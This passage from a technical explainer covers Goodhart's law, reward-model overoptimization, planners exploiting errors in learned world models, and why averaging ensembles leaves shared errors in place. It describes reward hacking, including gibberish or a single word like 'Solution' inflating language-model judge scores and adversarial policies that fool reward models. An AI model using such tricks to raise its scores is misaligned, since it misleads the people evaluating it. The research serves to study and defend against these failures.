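Goodhart's law is often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this can happen, and shrinkage addresses only some of them.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when a measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for the measure also selects for noise. Garrabrant's post *Goodhart Taxonomy* lists the optimizer's curse as an example. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form to beat ("just use Bayes!"), and shrinkage was designed for it.

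Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection moves into a region where the usual relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Height helps in basketball, but the tallest person on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. A model may be too simple, like a straight line fitted to a curve that looks straight over the observed range. Or the relationship itself may change, as when wind exceeds the speed an instrument was built to measure and the readings become too low.

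The case with 100 important inputs is extremal. The true value can't go above 10, so most of a very high score has to be error, even though half of a random plan's score is real. Shrinking the scores using figures from random plans doesn't account for this. A Bayesian who knew which 100 inputs mattered would get the right answer, but accuracy on random plans doesn't provide that knowledge. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests choosing an option with a high but not extreme score, to stay where the relationship between score and true value is known to hold.

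Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goal, such as a player who lies about his height to get onto a team. Despite the name, most adversarial examples don't fit this definition, because a procedure that searches for higher classifier scores has no separate goal. The distinction matters for correcting errors because an analyst can use past measurements to estimate how often a measuring tape is wrong and by how much, but players who learn how the analyst uses those estimates can change what they report.

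Manheim and Garrabrant also describe causal Goodhart, where a measure correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, a reward model (a learned model that scores text by predicting how much people will prefer it) may learn to reward length. Selecting for a high score then yields longer answers that aren't better.

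### Heavy-tailed errors

Even when errors are independent of the true values, shrinkage depends on how common extreme errors are. In the strict sense, a distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses a chooser that accepts only options scoring above a threshold, and then raises the threshold. If errors have light enough tails and true values have no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted options grows without limit. If errors have much heavier tails than true values, that average eventually falls back to the average of all options.

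For example, suppose true values are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and errors have a variance of 3. The errors might be normal or follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has the same variance but heavier tails.

| Score | Average true value, normal errors | Average true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.04 |

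The usual formula works in both cases at a score of 4. At a score of 100, it estimates a true value of 25, which is far too high if errors are heavy-tailed, because one enormous error is a much more likely explanation for the score. The correct posterior mean still removes the overstatement, but it ranks the option that scores 4 above the one that scores 100, so the hybrid rule that worked well at Meta would be a mistake here. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly finds that the score and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores when the error has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's.

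Light tails aren't sufficient if the size of the error depends on the true value. In a counterexample by Kwa and colleagues, true values are again standard normal. Options worth between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a variance of 4, and all others have no error. The scores are unbiased at every true value, but an option that scores 10 is almost certainly worth between −1 and 1 and has a large error. Kwa and colleagues say the average true value approaches 0 as the threshold rises. The calculation gives 1, but either way, raising the threshold eventually stops helping.

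They also tested two reward models. The scores that one of them gave to 16,000 responses from a chat model looked approximately normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. This is reassuring for a search that samples responses and picks the best, but less so for a directed search. In the 10,000-input example, the errors of random plans are also almost exactly normal, yet one plan has an error of 100 standard deviations. Kwa and colleagues ran a directed search for high-scoring text and found nothing with a very high reward, but they point out that it covered only a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

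### Weak and strong search

We can compare searches by how far they move from the options a random draw would produce. The usual measure is KL divergence, which is zero if the search changes nothing. Choosing the best of N random draws gives a divergence of at most ln N − 1 + 1/N, or about 13 for a million draws. Always choosing the plan that lines up with all 10,000 errors gives 10,000 × ln 2, or about 6,900. Following slopes or flipping inputs can get close to that plan, but random sampling can't, because each further unit of divergence requires about 2.7 times as many samples.

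Sampling is efficient at small distances from a language model's original behavior. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) calculated the highest average reward that any method could achieve at a given divergence from that behavior. Choosing the best of N responses came close to the limit, while three common training methods fell well short. Long training is a stronger search because it can keep moving the model further from its original behavior.

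Developers often limit this movement by reducing the reward by λ times the KL divergence. If training reaches its optimum, it multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(reward/λ), up to a common factor. If the reward model overstates a response by 3, the error alone multiplies its relative probability by about 20 when λ = 1, 403 when λ = 0.5, and 160,000 when λ = 0.25. Monteiro Paes and colleagues likewise find that the loss from an imperfect reward model grows exponentially with its error and with 1/λ. Kwa and colleagues show that the KL penalty can fail completely if errors are heavy-tailed, because a policy can raise its average reward without limit, for almost no penalty, by very rarely producing a hugely overrated response.

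A large search can still be worthwhile. Chemists use docking programs to predict how well the molecules in enormous libraries will bind to a protein. According to *Recent Advances in Omics, Computational Models, and Advanced Screening Methods*, the best scores improve with the logarithm of the library's size, but larger libraries are also more likely to contain molecules that score well only because of flaws in the scoring. In *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands*, a search of 2.6 billion molecules nevertheless led to more potent compounds in the laboratory than a search of 7 million, and to a higher success rate among the top-scoring molecules. The comparison is limited because the chemists tested only 34 molecules from the smaller library. In both searches they chose from a fixed list, so the searches were very large versions of picking the best random plan.

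Errors can be easy to trigger with text. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) cites work in which adding the word "Solution", or just a colon, led language model judges to give answers high scores regardless of quality. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) automated the search by training a policy to write responses that one reward model scored highly and a second scored poorly. Against three leading reward models, the policy produced a response that the targeted model scored above a better one more than 80% of the time. Some of these responses had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle.

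Bukharin and colleagues also tested the attack using a third reward model as the true standard. The attacking policy succeeded on 99% of the training prompts. A policy trained only to raise the target's score succeeded on 8%, even when it was trained for three times as many steps as gave the best results. Ordinary training is much less effective at finding errors than a search designed to find them, presumably because raising the score often also means writing a better response. The researchers then added about 1,000 of the bad responses to the reward model's training data, labeled as worse than ordinary ones. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked, and they could train policies against the repaired model for three times as many steps before quality suffered. They didn't show that a different attack would fail too.

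## Do planners exploit their world models, and can this be ruled out?

Planners often exploit the errors in their world models, though how often depends heavily on the task, the model and the search. Nobody can rule it out in general. One theorem rules out large reversals when the planner looks only a few steps ahead, but only if the model is accurate everywhere.

### A ball through the bottom of a cup

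*How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that planned by predicting video of what its arm would do. It reports that the planner could exploit inaccuracies in the model, which made the robot's performance inconsistent.

In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021), Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues studied the problem in five simulated tasks: a pole on a cart, a finger that spins an object, a cup with a ball on a string, a two-legged walker and a humanoid. For each task, they trained neural networks on 500 recorded episodes to predict the next state from the current state and action. A planner then sampled a few hundred action sequences, simulated them with the networks, updated its plan towards the best ones, carried out the plan's first action and repeated the process. Lutter and colleagues tuned this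 planner on the real simulator and kept its settings fixed when they swapped in the learned models.

The planner often overestimated its reward when it used the learned models, but rarely when it used the real simulator. In four tasks, the most common gap between predicted and actual reward with the learned models was zero, and the planner earned only slightly less than it did with the real simulator. In the humanoid task, the planner failed completely. It overestimated its reward at almost every time step, and its plans had the humanoid floating in midair.

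In the cup task, plans often sent the ball through the bottom of the cup. The networks predicted collisions between the ball and the cup in ordinary trajectories, and missed them only in action sequences found by the planner's search.

A model's fit to recorded data poorly predicted how well it would work for planning. When Lutter and colleagues trained networks to predict further ahead, the average squared error kept falling, but the reward was highest with training on three to five steps. In the cup task, the planner earned a high reward only with a coarse time step, even though the error was about ten times as large as with a finer one. The model needed to keep the ball from passing through the cup, but it didn't have to follow the ball precisely after a bounce.

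More recent work supports this. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports that released models can fit rewards about equally well and still differ widely in the return a planner gets from them. One reason may be that a few transitions matter far more than the rest. *Events, Not Pixels* (2026) reports that in a world model of the Atari game Seaquest, correcting three transitions around a reward removed almost all of the error in the predicted return, while correcting three random ones removed little. Errors in so few transitions barely change the average error over all transitions.

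Lutter and colleagues also averaged the rewards predicted by ensembles, or groups of networks trained for the same task. For one type of network, this doubled the reward in the cup task and raised it by up to 20% in the others. But the floating humanoid and the ball that passed through the cup both came from planning with ensembles of five. The researchers concluded that ensembles are not enough to prevent exploitation.

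### Planner overfitting

Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared the problem to overfitting in statistics, where a flexible curve follows the noise in its data. Statisticians respond by allowing only simpler curves, and a planner can likewise choose from a smaller set of policies. If it picks the policy in the set that the model rates highest, then

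true value lost ≤ value given up by using only this set + 2 × the model's largest error about any policy in the set.

The factor of 2 appears because the model may both overrate the chosen policy and underrate the best one. As the set of policies grows, the first term can only fall and the second can only rise, so an intermediate size may be best.

Arumugam and colleagues tested three ways to restrict the set. The first, which Jiang and colleagues had proposed in 2015, is to plan with a lower discount factor γ. A reward k steps away counts for γ^k of its full value, so a planner with a low γ mostly ignores the distant future, and fewer policies can be optimal. Random environments with ten states and two actions have 1,024 policies that assign one action to each state. From a curve fitted to simulations, the researchers estimated that only about 20 of these could be optimal at γ = 0.99 under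 any transition probabilities, and only one at γ = 0. An intermediate γ gave the best real performance, and the best γ rose as the model had more data.

The second method makes the policy act at random some of the time, so it can't depend on a precise sequence of actions. This method produced nearly the same pattern.

The third method limits the size of the policy. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft-landing task, Arumugam and colleagues trained policy networks inside a learned model and varied their size from 1 to 2,000 hidden units. Larger policies kept scoring better in the model, but beyond about 250 units they did worse in the real environment. Finding the best size therefore requires tests in the real environment.

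### Longer searches, worse plans

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured exploitation in three released world models that turn camera images into a compressed description and predict how it will change. The planner searches for actions whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal. In the standard version, it samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples new sequences around those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. Tian and colleagues carried out the plan after every round to see whether it worked.

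In a task called Wall, where the planner must steer through a door between two rooms, its plans solved 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling through the standard 30 rounds. In one case the model predicted that the final plan would reach the goal, but the plan ended on the wrong side of the wall.

In seven of the 13 tested combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier round's plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. These rates overstate the net loss from searching too long, because later rounds also solve new problems. On Wall, the plans from all rounds together solved 122 problems. The final plan solved 58 of them, but the best single round solved only about 83. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, the final plan failed on 16% of the problems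 solved earlier, while overall success fell only from 68% to 64%.

The model's predictions were almost useless for spotting the bad plans. The model scored the failing plan higher in every case where Tian and colleagues could compare it with an earlier successful plan for the same problem (61 problems on Wall and 21 with the cube). Limiting each action to the range in the training data reduced the failure rate on Wall from 52% to 37% but left it at 16% for the cube. The failing cube plans used ordinary actions in combinations that the model mispredicted.

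These errors can be partly repaired. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer actions from the predicted states, and penalized plans whose actions didn't match the inferred ones. This raised success on Wall from 39% to 76%. Part of the problem on Wall was that position labels in the training data disagreed with the images, and a model fine-tuned on corrected labels reached 82%. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) proposes a more general repair, which is to run the planner's action sequences in the real environment or an accurate simulator and train the model on the recorded results.

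Planners can overestimate returns without exploiting their models. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared predicted and received returns for several planners in a simulated navigation task. Every planner's prediction was too high, by 2.05 to 2.19 with a ten-step horizon and by 2.41 to 2.56 with a thirty-step horizon. The values they used for the distant future came from a method deliberately biased upward. Because the excess was nearly the same for every planner, it looks more like an error common to all plans than like exploitation.

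### What short horizons and replanning do

*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) found little sign of exploitation in Acrobot Swingup, a task where a controller has to swing a two-part pendulum upright. Predicted and actual returns were close across 30 test episodes. The planner looked 15 steps ahead, took one action and then planned again. Spieler and Behnke say the short horizon is probably the reason, and that replanning may help too.

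Errors have less time to build up over a short horizon. Suppose each predicted step takes the simulated state one unit further from the truth, and the error in that step's reward equals the distance. Over H steps, the errors in the total reward can add up to 1 + 2 + … + H = H(H + 1)/2, which is 15 for five steps, 120 for fifteen and 1,275 for fifty. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives the same quadratic growth for models in which an error in the state neither grows nor fades by itself. A short plan also has fewer actions for a search to adjust, so the search can combine fewer small errors in the same direction.

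Replanning replaces the predicted state with the observed one, so if the ball isn't where the model predicted, the next plan starts from where it is. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) recommends both measures over making single-step predictions look better. But replanning doesn't change the model, so the next search can find the same error again. Lutter and colleagues' planner replanned up to 100 times a second and still tried to send the ball through the cup. In the cube task, Tian and colleagues' planner succeeded 70% of the time with replanning alone and 81% with their penalty added.

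A short horizon doesn't rule out exploitation either. The plans that failed on Wall covered only five predicted states, and the cup planner planned only 19 steps ahead, not many more than Dream-MPC.

Two other features of the Dream-MPC experiment may explain more of its result. First, its search was weak. It started from five slightly different versions of what a trained policy would do and improved each with a single gradient step. It used 75 model evaluations per action, compared with 120,000 for two of the planners it was tested against. Second, the system kept retraining its world model on data the planner collected, so many of the errors the planner ran into would have shown up in the training data. By contrast, Lutter and colleagues used fixed recordings, and Tian and colleagues used models that had already been trained.

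Looking only a few steps ahead also has a drawback, because the planner must estimate everything that happens later in some other way. It usually uses a learned value function, which has errors of its own. When Spieler and Behnke studied a harder task, making a simulated dog run, the value estimates of one widely used system were too high early in training and too low by the end.

### World models that train robots

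Researchers also train robot policies inside large world models, using simulated attempts that are often predicted video. Training is a long search, so model errors that make bad actions look good can badly harm the policy.

Many of these models predict success too often. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, ran altered action sequences in a simulator and collected 484 that failed. A released world model gave 79% of them a value above 0.5, the researchers' cutoff for predicting success. The model also gave successful sequences almost the same average value as failed ones, which is worse for a planner than optimism alone. *VLAW* (2026) attributes such optimism to training data made up mostly of successful demonstrations. In an example from *MiraBench* (2026), the instruction describes a robot trying and failing to lift a milk carton, but the video model shows it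 succeeding.

Xu and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on both failed and successful variations. Across four training runs, the share of failures given high values fell to between 30% and 43%. In the run they report most fully, the average difference in value between successes and failures rose from almost nothing to 0.28, but the share of successes given low values also rose, from 31% to 38%. On another set of tasks, the original model gave high values to only 2.5% of failures, because it gave low values to nearly everything. A less optimistic model therefore isn't necessarily better at choosing.

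World models can predict success rates well for policies that were not optimized against them. In *PlayWorld* (2026), predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.88 across a wide range of robot policies. Accurate prediction is harder when a policy is trained against the model, because the policy changes during training. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, notes that a fixed simulator fails most often in situations that only the changed policy reaches. *WoVR* (2026) shows a robot that grasps an object in the model's prediction but misses it in reality. To address this, *WoVR* updates the model as the policy changes.

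These errors are systematic, so more training doesn't average them out. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) shows that random noise in a world model's rewards only makes each training step less reliable, while a fixed bias shifts the average direction of the steps.

Imperfect world models can still be very useful. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), training with feedback from a world model raised a robot's average success rate on four real tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. *A Case of Mistaken Identity* (2026) trained one policy in an existing world model and another in a repaired version, then ran each 200 times on a real robot. The policy trained in the existing model succeeded 46.0% of the time, compared with 76.5% for the one trained in the repaired model. Exploitation may not explain all of that difference, since a policy can also fail because it learned too little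 about some action from the model.

### When does a model reverse the order of two policies?

All of these measurements concern particular models and searches. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) takes up the general question of when exploitation is possible at all. It considers transition models, which give the probability of each next state after each action. Let T be the true one and T′ the learned one, and let J_T(π) be the total discounted reward that policy π earns on average under T. The two models are exploitable, relative to a task and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

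J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

A learned model is exploitable in this sense if there are two policies, π and π′, where π is really better but the model scores π′ higher. A model that overrates every policy by the same amount isn't exploitable under this definition. The definition requires only that a reversed pair exists and doesn't involve a search.

The main theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and actions. It excludes models that give every policy the same value and models that rank all policies in their true order. Every other model is exploitable if the set of policies contains an open subset, meaning that it includes some policy that gives every action a positive probability, along with all policies with slightly different probabilities. The set of all policies that depend only on the current state meets this condition. These models remain exploitable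 even if the set is restricted to policies within a fixed distance of the best one, or to policies that are almost deterministic. A separate proof covers the set of all policies that may change over time.

The proof compares the slopes of the true value and the model's value. Suppose a policy has two adjustable probabilities, A and B. Near some setting, raising A increases the true value at a rate of 1, and changing B has no effect. The model's value also rises at a rate of 1 with A, but it wrongly rises at the same rate with B. Raising A by 0.01 and lowering B by 0.02 then increases the true value by 0.01 and reduces the model's value by 0.01, so the old and new policies form a reversed pair. A change like this exists unless the two slopes point in exactly the same direction. If they do so throughout an open subset, the true value and the model's value must rank all policies identically.

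In the same example, a reversal can matter very little. If the model's slope for B is only 0.01, a reversed pair still exists, but lowering B by 0.2 and raising A by 0.001 changes the true value and the model's value by only 0.001 each.

A model can also be inaccurate and have no reversals. In one of the paper's examples, the second model is the first with 30% of each transition replaced by a jump to a random state. The two models still agree on the order of policies that vary in a single number.

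### Does a short list of policies help?

The theorem doesn't apply to a planner that chooses from a fixed, finite list, because such a list has no open subset. For errors in the reward function, Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that, apart from a degenerate case, any finite list of policies allows a second reward function that ranks the policies differently from the first without reversing any pair. The second function can do this by giving equal rank to two policies that the first ranks differently.

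No such guarantee exists for transition models. The paper's counterexample has two states and three policies. The first policy gets a reward of 1 at every step, the second gets 0, and the third gets 1 in one state and 0 in the other. With γ = 0.9, the first policy has a value of 10, the second 0, and the third between 0.5 and 9.5, whatever the transition probabilities are. Every transition model therefore ranks the three policies in the same order, so none gives a different ranking, with or without a reversal.

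No error in the transitions could mislead a planner choosing from that particular list. The counterexample removes a general guarantee, but it doesn't prove that exploitation is unavoidable on finite lists. Some lists are safe, and the paper leaves open whether any simple condition distinguishes them from the unsafe ones.

### The safe horizon

A relaxed version of the definition ignores small reversals. It calls two models ε-exploitable only if both of them prefer different policies by more than ε. Suppose each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. For each state and action, measure how much probability the learned model puts in the wrong place, and let δ be the largest such amount. Then the models are not ε-exploitable on any set of policies as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is no longer than

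H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

If a model has error δ, its estimate of any one policy's value can be off by only a limited amount, which grows with the horizon. For the model to rank two policies in the wrong order, with both the true gap and the estimated gap larger than ε, its estimate for at least one of them must be off by more than ε. H is the horizon at which the largest possible error reaches ε.

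For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives H = (2 + √400)/2 = 11, or a γ of about 0.91. As an example, a machine earns 1 per step until it breaks down, and nothing afterwards. With a horizon of 11, it is worth 11/(1 + 10p), where p is the probability that it breaks down at each step. If running it slowly never breaks it and running it fast has a 1% chance of breaking it at each step, slow running is worth 11 and fast running 10. A model that swaps these probabilities also swaps the values. The true preference for slow running and the model's preference for fast running are then both exactly 1, so a longer horizon would break the limit. At a horizon of 100, the two values would be 100 and about 50.

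| Largest error in the transition probabilities, δ | Safe horizon for ε = 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 4.2 |
| 0.01 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 32.6 |
| 0.0001 | 101 |

A horizon about ten times as long requires a model about a hundred times as accurate. That accuracy has to hold for every state and action, including those missing from the training data. A model that gets one collision completely wrong has δ = 1 and a safe horizon of 2, even if it is perfect everywhere else. So does a deterministic model that predicts the state next to the right one, even if the two are almost the same. The result also covers only finite environments, and using it requires knowing δ, which depends on the true probabilities.

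Even within the safe horizon, a planner that chooses a policy its model rates highest can lose more than ε, up to 2ε. Suppose the model estimates that slow and fast running each break the machine 1% of the time, while the true figures are 0% and 2%. The model is again off by at most 0.01, and it rates both at 10. A planner that chooses fast running gets 9.17 instead of 11, a loss of 1.83. This isn't a reversal, because the model rates the two equally.

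Actual reversals can be much smaller than the worst case. In two of the paper's examples with an effective horizon of 10, the errors allow reversals as large as 8.79 and 8.52, but the largest actual reversals are 0.66 and 4.35. Even a large reversal does no harm unless the search reaches the overrated policy and ranks it above everything else it has found. In two of Tian and colleagues' 13 combinations, plans from earlier rounds had solved a total of 96 problems, and the final plans failed on none of them, even though the world models were surely imperfect.

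## How much of the error does averaging several models remove?

Averaging the scores of several models reduces the errors that differ between them but not the errors they share. If any two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, even an infinitely large ensemble removes only half of the error variance, and a longer search can undo that benefit. For example, Lutter and colleagues' planner averaged five networks and still planned for a humanoid to float in midair.

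### Shared and model-specific errors

Suppose J models score the same option. Each model's error on it has two parts:

error of model j = c + u_j.

The shared error c is the same for every model, and the model-specific error u_j averages zero across models. If models trained on the robot's data rate a gravel route six minutes too fast on average, and one of them rates it eight minutes too fast, then c is 6 minutes and that model's u_j is 2 minutes.

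The error of the average score is c plus the average of the u_j. Adding models shrinks the average of the u_j towards zero but leaves c unchanged, so the average score still makes the route look six minutes too fast.

To see how much averaging helps overall, consider all the options that a search might score. Let σ² be the variance of one model's error across those options, and let ρ be the correlation between two models' errors. If c and the u_j are independent, c has a variance of ρσ² and each u_j has a variance of (1 − ρ)σ². The average of J errors is their sum divided by J, and the variance of the sum contains J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances of ρσ². So

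variance of the average = [Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²]/J² = σ²[1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J].

As J grows, the first term in the last brackets goes to zero and the second goes to ρ.

This ρ is a correlation across models, whereas the correlation in the gravel yard was across options. Averaging does not remove an error that every model shares, and that error can put the wrong option first if it is larger for some options than for others. If the error is the same for every option, it does not affect the ranking.

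The average of n models with independent errors would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting this equal to the formula above gives the effective number of models:

J/[1 + (J − 1)ρ].

| Models in the ensemble | Effective number, ρ = 0.1 | Effective number, ρ = 0.5 | Effective number, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.82 | 1.33 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 3.08 | 1.60 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 5.26 | 1.82 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 9.17 | 1.98 | 1.11 |
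| Infinitely many | 10 | 2 | 1.11 |

With ρ = 0.5, four models count as 1.6 independent ones, and infinitely many count as 2. The limit is always 1/ρ.

Decision analysts knew about this limit long before neural network ensembles. Clemen and Winkler (1985) found in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that several sources with correlated errors are worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper bounds on their precision "tend to be remarkably low".

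Ignoring the correlation leads to too little shrinkage. Suppose the error variance σ² and the variance of the true values are both 1, and the errors of four models have a pairwise correlation of 0.5. An analyst who treats the errors as independent calculates a variance of 0.25 for their average and keeps 80% of each score. The actual variance is 0.625, so she should keep 62%. With infinitely many models, she would keep the whole score when she should keep two thirds of it.

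Adding one model with independent errors can reduce the error more than adding any number of models with correlated errors. The infinite ensemble has an error variance of 0.5, and more models of the same kind would not lower it. Adding a model whose error is independent of theirs, and has the same variance as any one of theirs, lowers the ensemble's error variance to 0.33 if the new model gets a third of the weight. Even a model with four times that error variance would lower it to 0.44 if it got a ninth of the weight.

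Replacing the average with the median or minimum doesn't remove the shared error, as Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) point out in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. If every model's score rises by 6, so do their mean, median and minimum. Taking the minimum lowers the scores of options on which the models disagree, but that disagreement comes from model-specific errors.

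### Thirty answers from one model

The extreme case is an ensemble made by asking one model the same question many times. Fortuna and Bertalanič collected 2.51 million answers from 15 language models to 529 questions that call for rough numerical estimates. They measured errors in orders of magnitude and split each error into the model's average error on that question, which all of its answers share, and a remainder. For the median model, the shared part made up 91% of the variance, so thirty answers count as about 1.1 independent answers.

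Averaging thirty answers reduced the typical error by a median of 1.7%. To test how much averaging would help if the answers were unbiased, the researchers gave each recorded error a random sign, which kept the size of the errors but centered the answers on the truth. Averaging thirty of these adjusted answers reduced the error by 74% to 79%.

The thirty answers scattered independently around the wrong number. Once the researchers subtracted the shared error, the correlation between answers in the same team was close to zero.

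Forecasters of infectious diseases have found a similar gap with separately built models. According to *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), an ensemble of forecasts had 34% less error than a simple baseline, while the best single model had 33% less. If the models had been unbiased and their errors uncorrelated, the ensemble would have had 97% less.

### Picking the best of K candidates

The variance of the average doesn't determine how much harm the remaining errors do, because a search selects for the options where those errors are largest. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) derives a limit on the overstatement when a search picks the candidate with the highest average score out of K.

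Let z_k be the error of the average score on candidate k, and suppose it averages zero over the candidates that the search might draw. Suppose also that it has light tails, in the sense that exp(tz_k) averages at most exp(t²v/2) for every number t. A normal error with variance v meets this condition exactly. Then, writing E for an average,

exp(t · E[max z]) ≤ E[exp(t · max z)] ≤ E[exp(tz_1) + … + exp(tz_K)] ≤ K · exp(t²v/2).

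The first step holds because the exponential function curves upwards, and the second because the largest of K positive numbers is no larger than their sum. Taking natural logarithms and dividing by t gives

E[max z] ≤ (log K)/t + tv/2.

The right side is smallest at t = √(2 log K/v), where it equals √(2v log K). The winner's error can't be larger than the largest error, so

expected overstatement ≤ √(2v log K).

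If the models also overrate every candidate by some constant amount, that amount adds to the overstatement but doesn't affect which candidate wins.

Nearly the same argument bounds regret. The winner scores at least as high as the truly best candidate, so its true value is lower by at most its own error minus the best candidate's error. That difference is at most the largest error minus the smallest, which averages no more than 2√(2v log K).

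The proof doesn't assume that errors on different options are independent, so the bound also holds when they are correlated. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper about random walks on networks, notes that independent normal errors are the worst case when K is large.

### When is the bound tight?

For independent normal errors, the expected largest error gets ever closer to the bound, in proportion, as K grows. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* gives the leading terms. With v = 1, the expected largest error is approximately

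√(2 log K) − [log log K + log 4π − 1.15]/√(8 log K),

and the second term slowly disappears. The bound is never far off even for small K. A lower limit in *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) implies that it is at most 2.1 times the expected largest error.

The overstatement equals the largest error if all candidates have the same true value. If their true values differ, the winner is often a good candidate with a moderate error, and the bound stays too high no matter how large K is. The last column below uses the formula from the discussion of correlated options and assumes that true values vary as much as the errors.

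| Candidates, K | Bound, v = 1 | Expected overstatement, equal true values | Expected overstatement, true values with variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.15 | 1.54 | 1.09 |
| 32 | 2.63 | 2.07 | 1.46 |
| 1,000 | 3.72 | 3.24 | 2.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.26 | 4.86 | 3.44 |

In simulations with up to 32 candidates, Afrin and Shihab found that the largest error reached at most 79% of its bound, and the overstatement reached at most 56% of its own bound.

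### How a longer search cancels the benefit

An infinite ensemble with ρ = 0.5 halves v. Squaring the number of candidates doubles log K, which restores the original bound:

√(2 · (v/2) · log K²) = √(2v log K).

The best of a million candidates under the infinite ensemble therefore has the same bound as the best of a thousand under a single model. If the candidates have equal true values and independent normal errors, the actual overstatements match at fewer than a million candidates. With v = 1, the overstatement for the best of a thousand is 3.24 under a single model and 2.29 under the infinite ensemble. The ensemble's overstatement reaches 3.24 at about 250,000 candidates.

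If the effective number of models is n, the ensemble divides v by n, so the number of candidates can rise from K to K^n before the bound returns to its level with one model. For a search that starts with 100 candidates, four models with ρ = 0.5 allow about 1,600, and infinitely many models with the same correlation allow 10,000. Four independent models would allow 100 million.

The benefit of averaging depends on how extensive the search is. Someone who samples a hundred responses and picks one would have to sample far more to lose that benefit. Planners that evaluate their model many thousands of times per action already search on a much larger scale, so they may lose it.

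### Two assumptions that searches can break

The bound assumes that the search doesn't steer its candidates towards the error. In the earlier example of a plan with 10,000 inputs, none of which has any real effect, each weight would be wrong by 0.0071 instead of 0.01 if an infinite ensemble halved the error variance. For 10,001 random plans, the bound on the overstatement would then be 3.0. But a search that flips each input in turn, which also scores 10,001 plans, would end with an error of 71, compared with 100 for the single model.

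Afrin and Shihab extend their bound to searches that use earlier scores to choose the next candidate, but only if the next candidate's error still averages zero given everything the search has seen. The flipping search breaks this condition almost immediately, and by its halfway point, its candidates have errors of about 35. Any search that moves towards the error will also break the condition. Afrin and Shihab warn that it can fail when a policy and its training data change together.

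The assumption of light tails matters just as much. Developers may know a reward model's mean squared error on ordinary responses, but they can infer little from it about the model's rare large errors. If they know only the mean squared error, v, the best they can do is bound the largest squared error among K candidates by the sum of all K squared errors, which averages Kv. The expected largest error is then at most √(Kv). With v = 1 and a thousand candidates, this bound is 31.6, compared with 3.7 for light tails.

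Some errors come close to this limit. Suppose a model overrates one response in a thousand by 31.6 and makes no other errors. Its mean squared error is 1, and a search that draws a thousand responses has a 63% chance of finding an overrated one. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that when a search samples N responses and picks the highest-scoring one, the loss in true value can grow as the square root of the product of N and the mean squared error, apart from logarithmic factors.

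Under these conditions, doubling the number of candidates, N, undoes the halving of v. The ideal N also changes little. In the bound that Huang and colleagues derive, the loss from not sampling a good response falls as 1/N, but the loss from error rises with N. The N that balances the two is proportional to the inverse cube root of the mean squared error, so an ensemble that halves that error justifies only about 26% more candidates.

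Heavy-tailed errors are still heavy-tailed after averaging. If four models have independent errors that follow the Student's t-distribution from the earlier example, an enormous error in their average almost always comes from one model with an error four times as large. Enormous errors are 16 times rarer in the average than in a single model, but their probability falls off at the same slow rate.

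### Training against a growing ensemble

When developers train a policy instead of picking from a sample, the KL penalty λ limits the search. Optimal training reweights each response in proportion to exp(score/λ). Monteiro Paes and colleagues use this to derive an exact formula for how much true value is lost by training on an imperfect score.

Let w be the factor by which training changes a response's probability. Since w averages 1 over the original model's responses, the gain in average true value equals the covariance between true value and w. Calculating this gain for training on the true values, and again for training on the reward model's scores, and then subtracting gives

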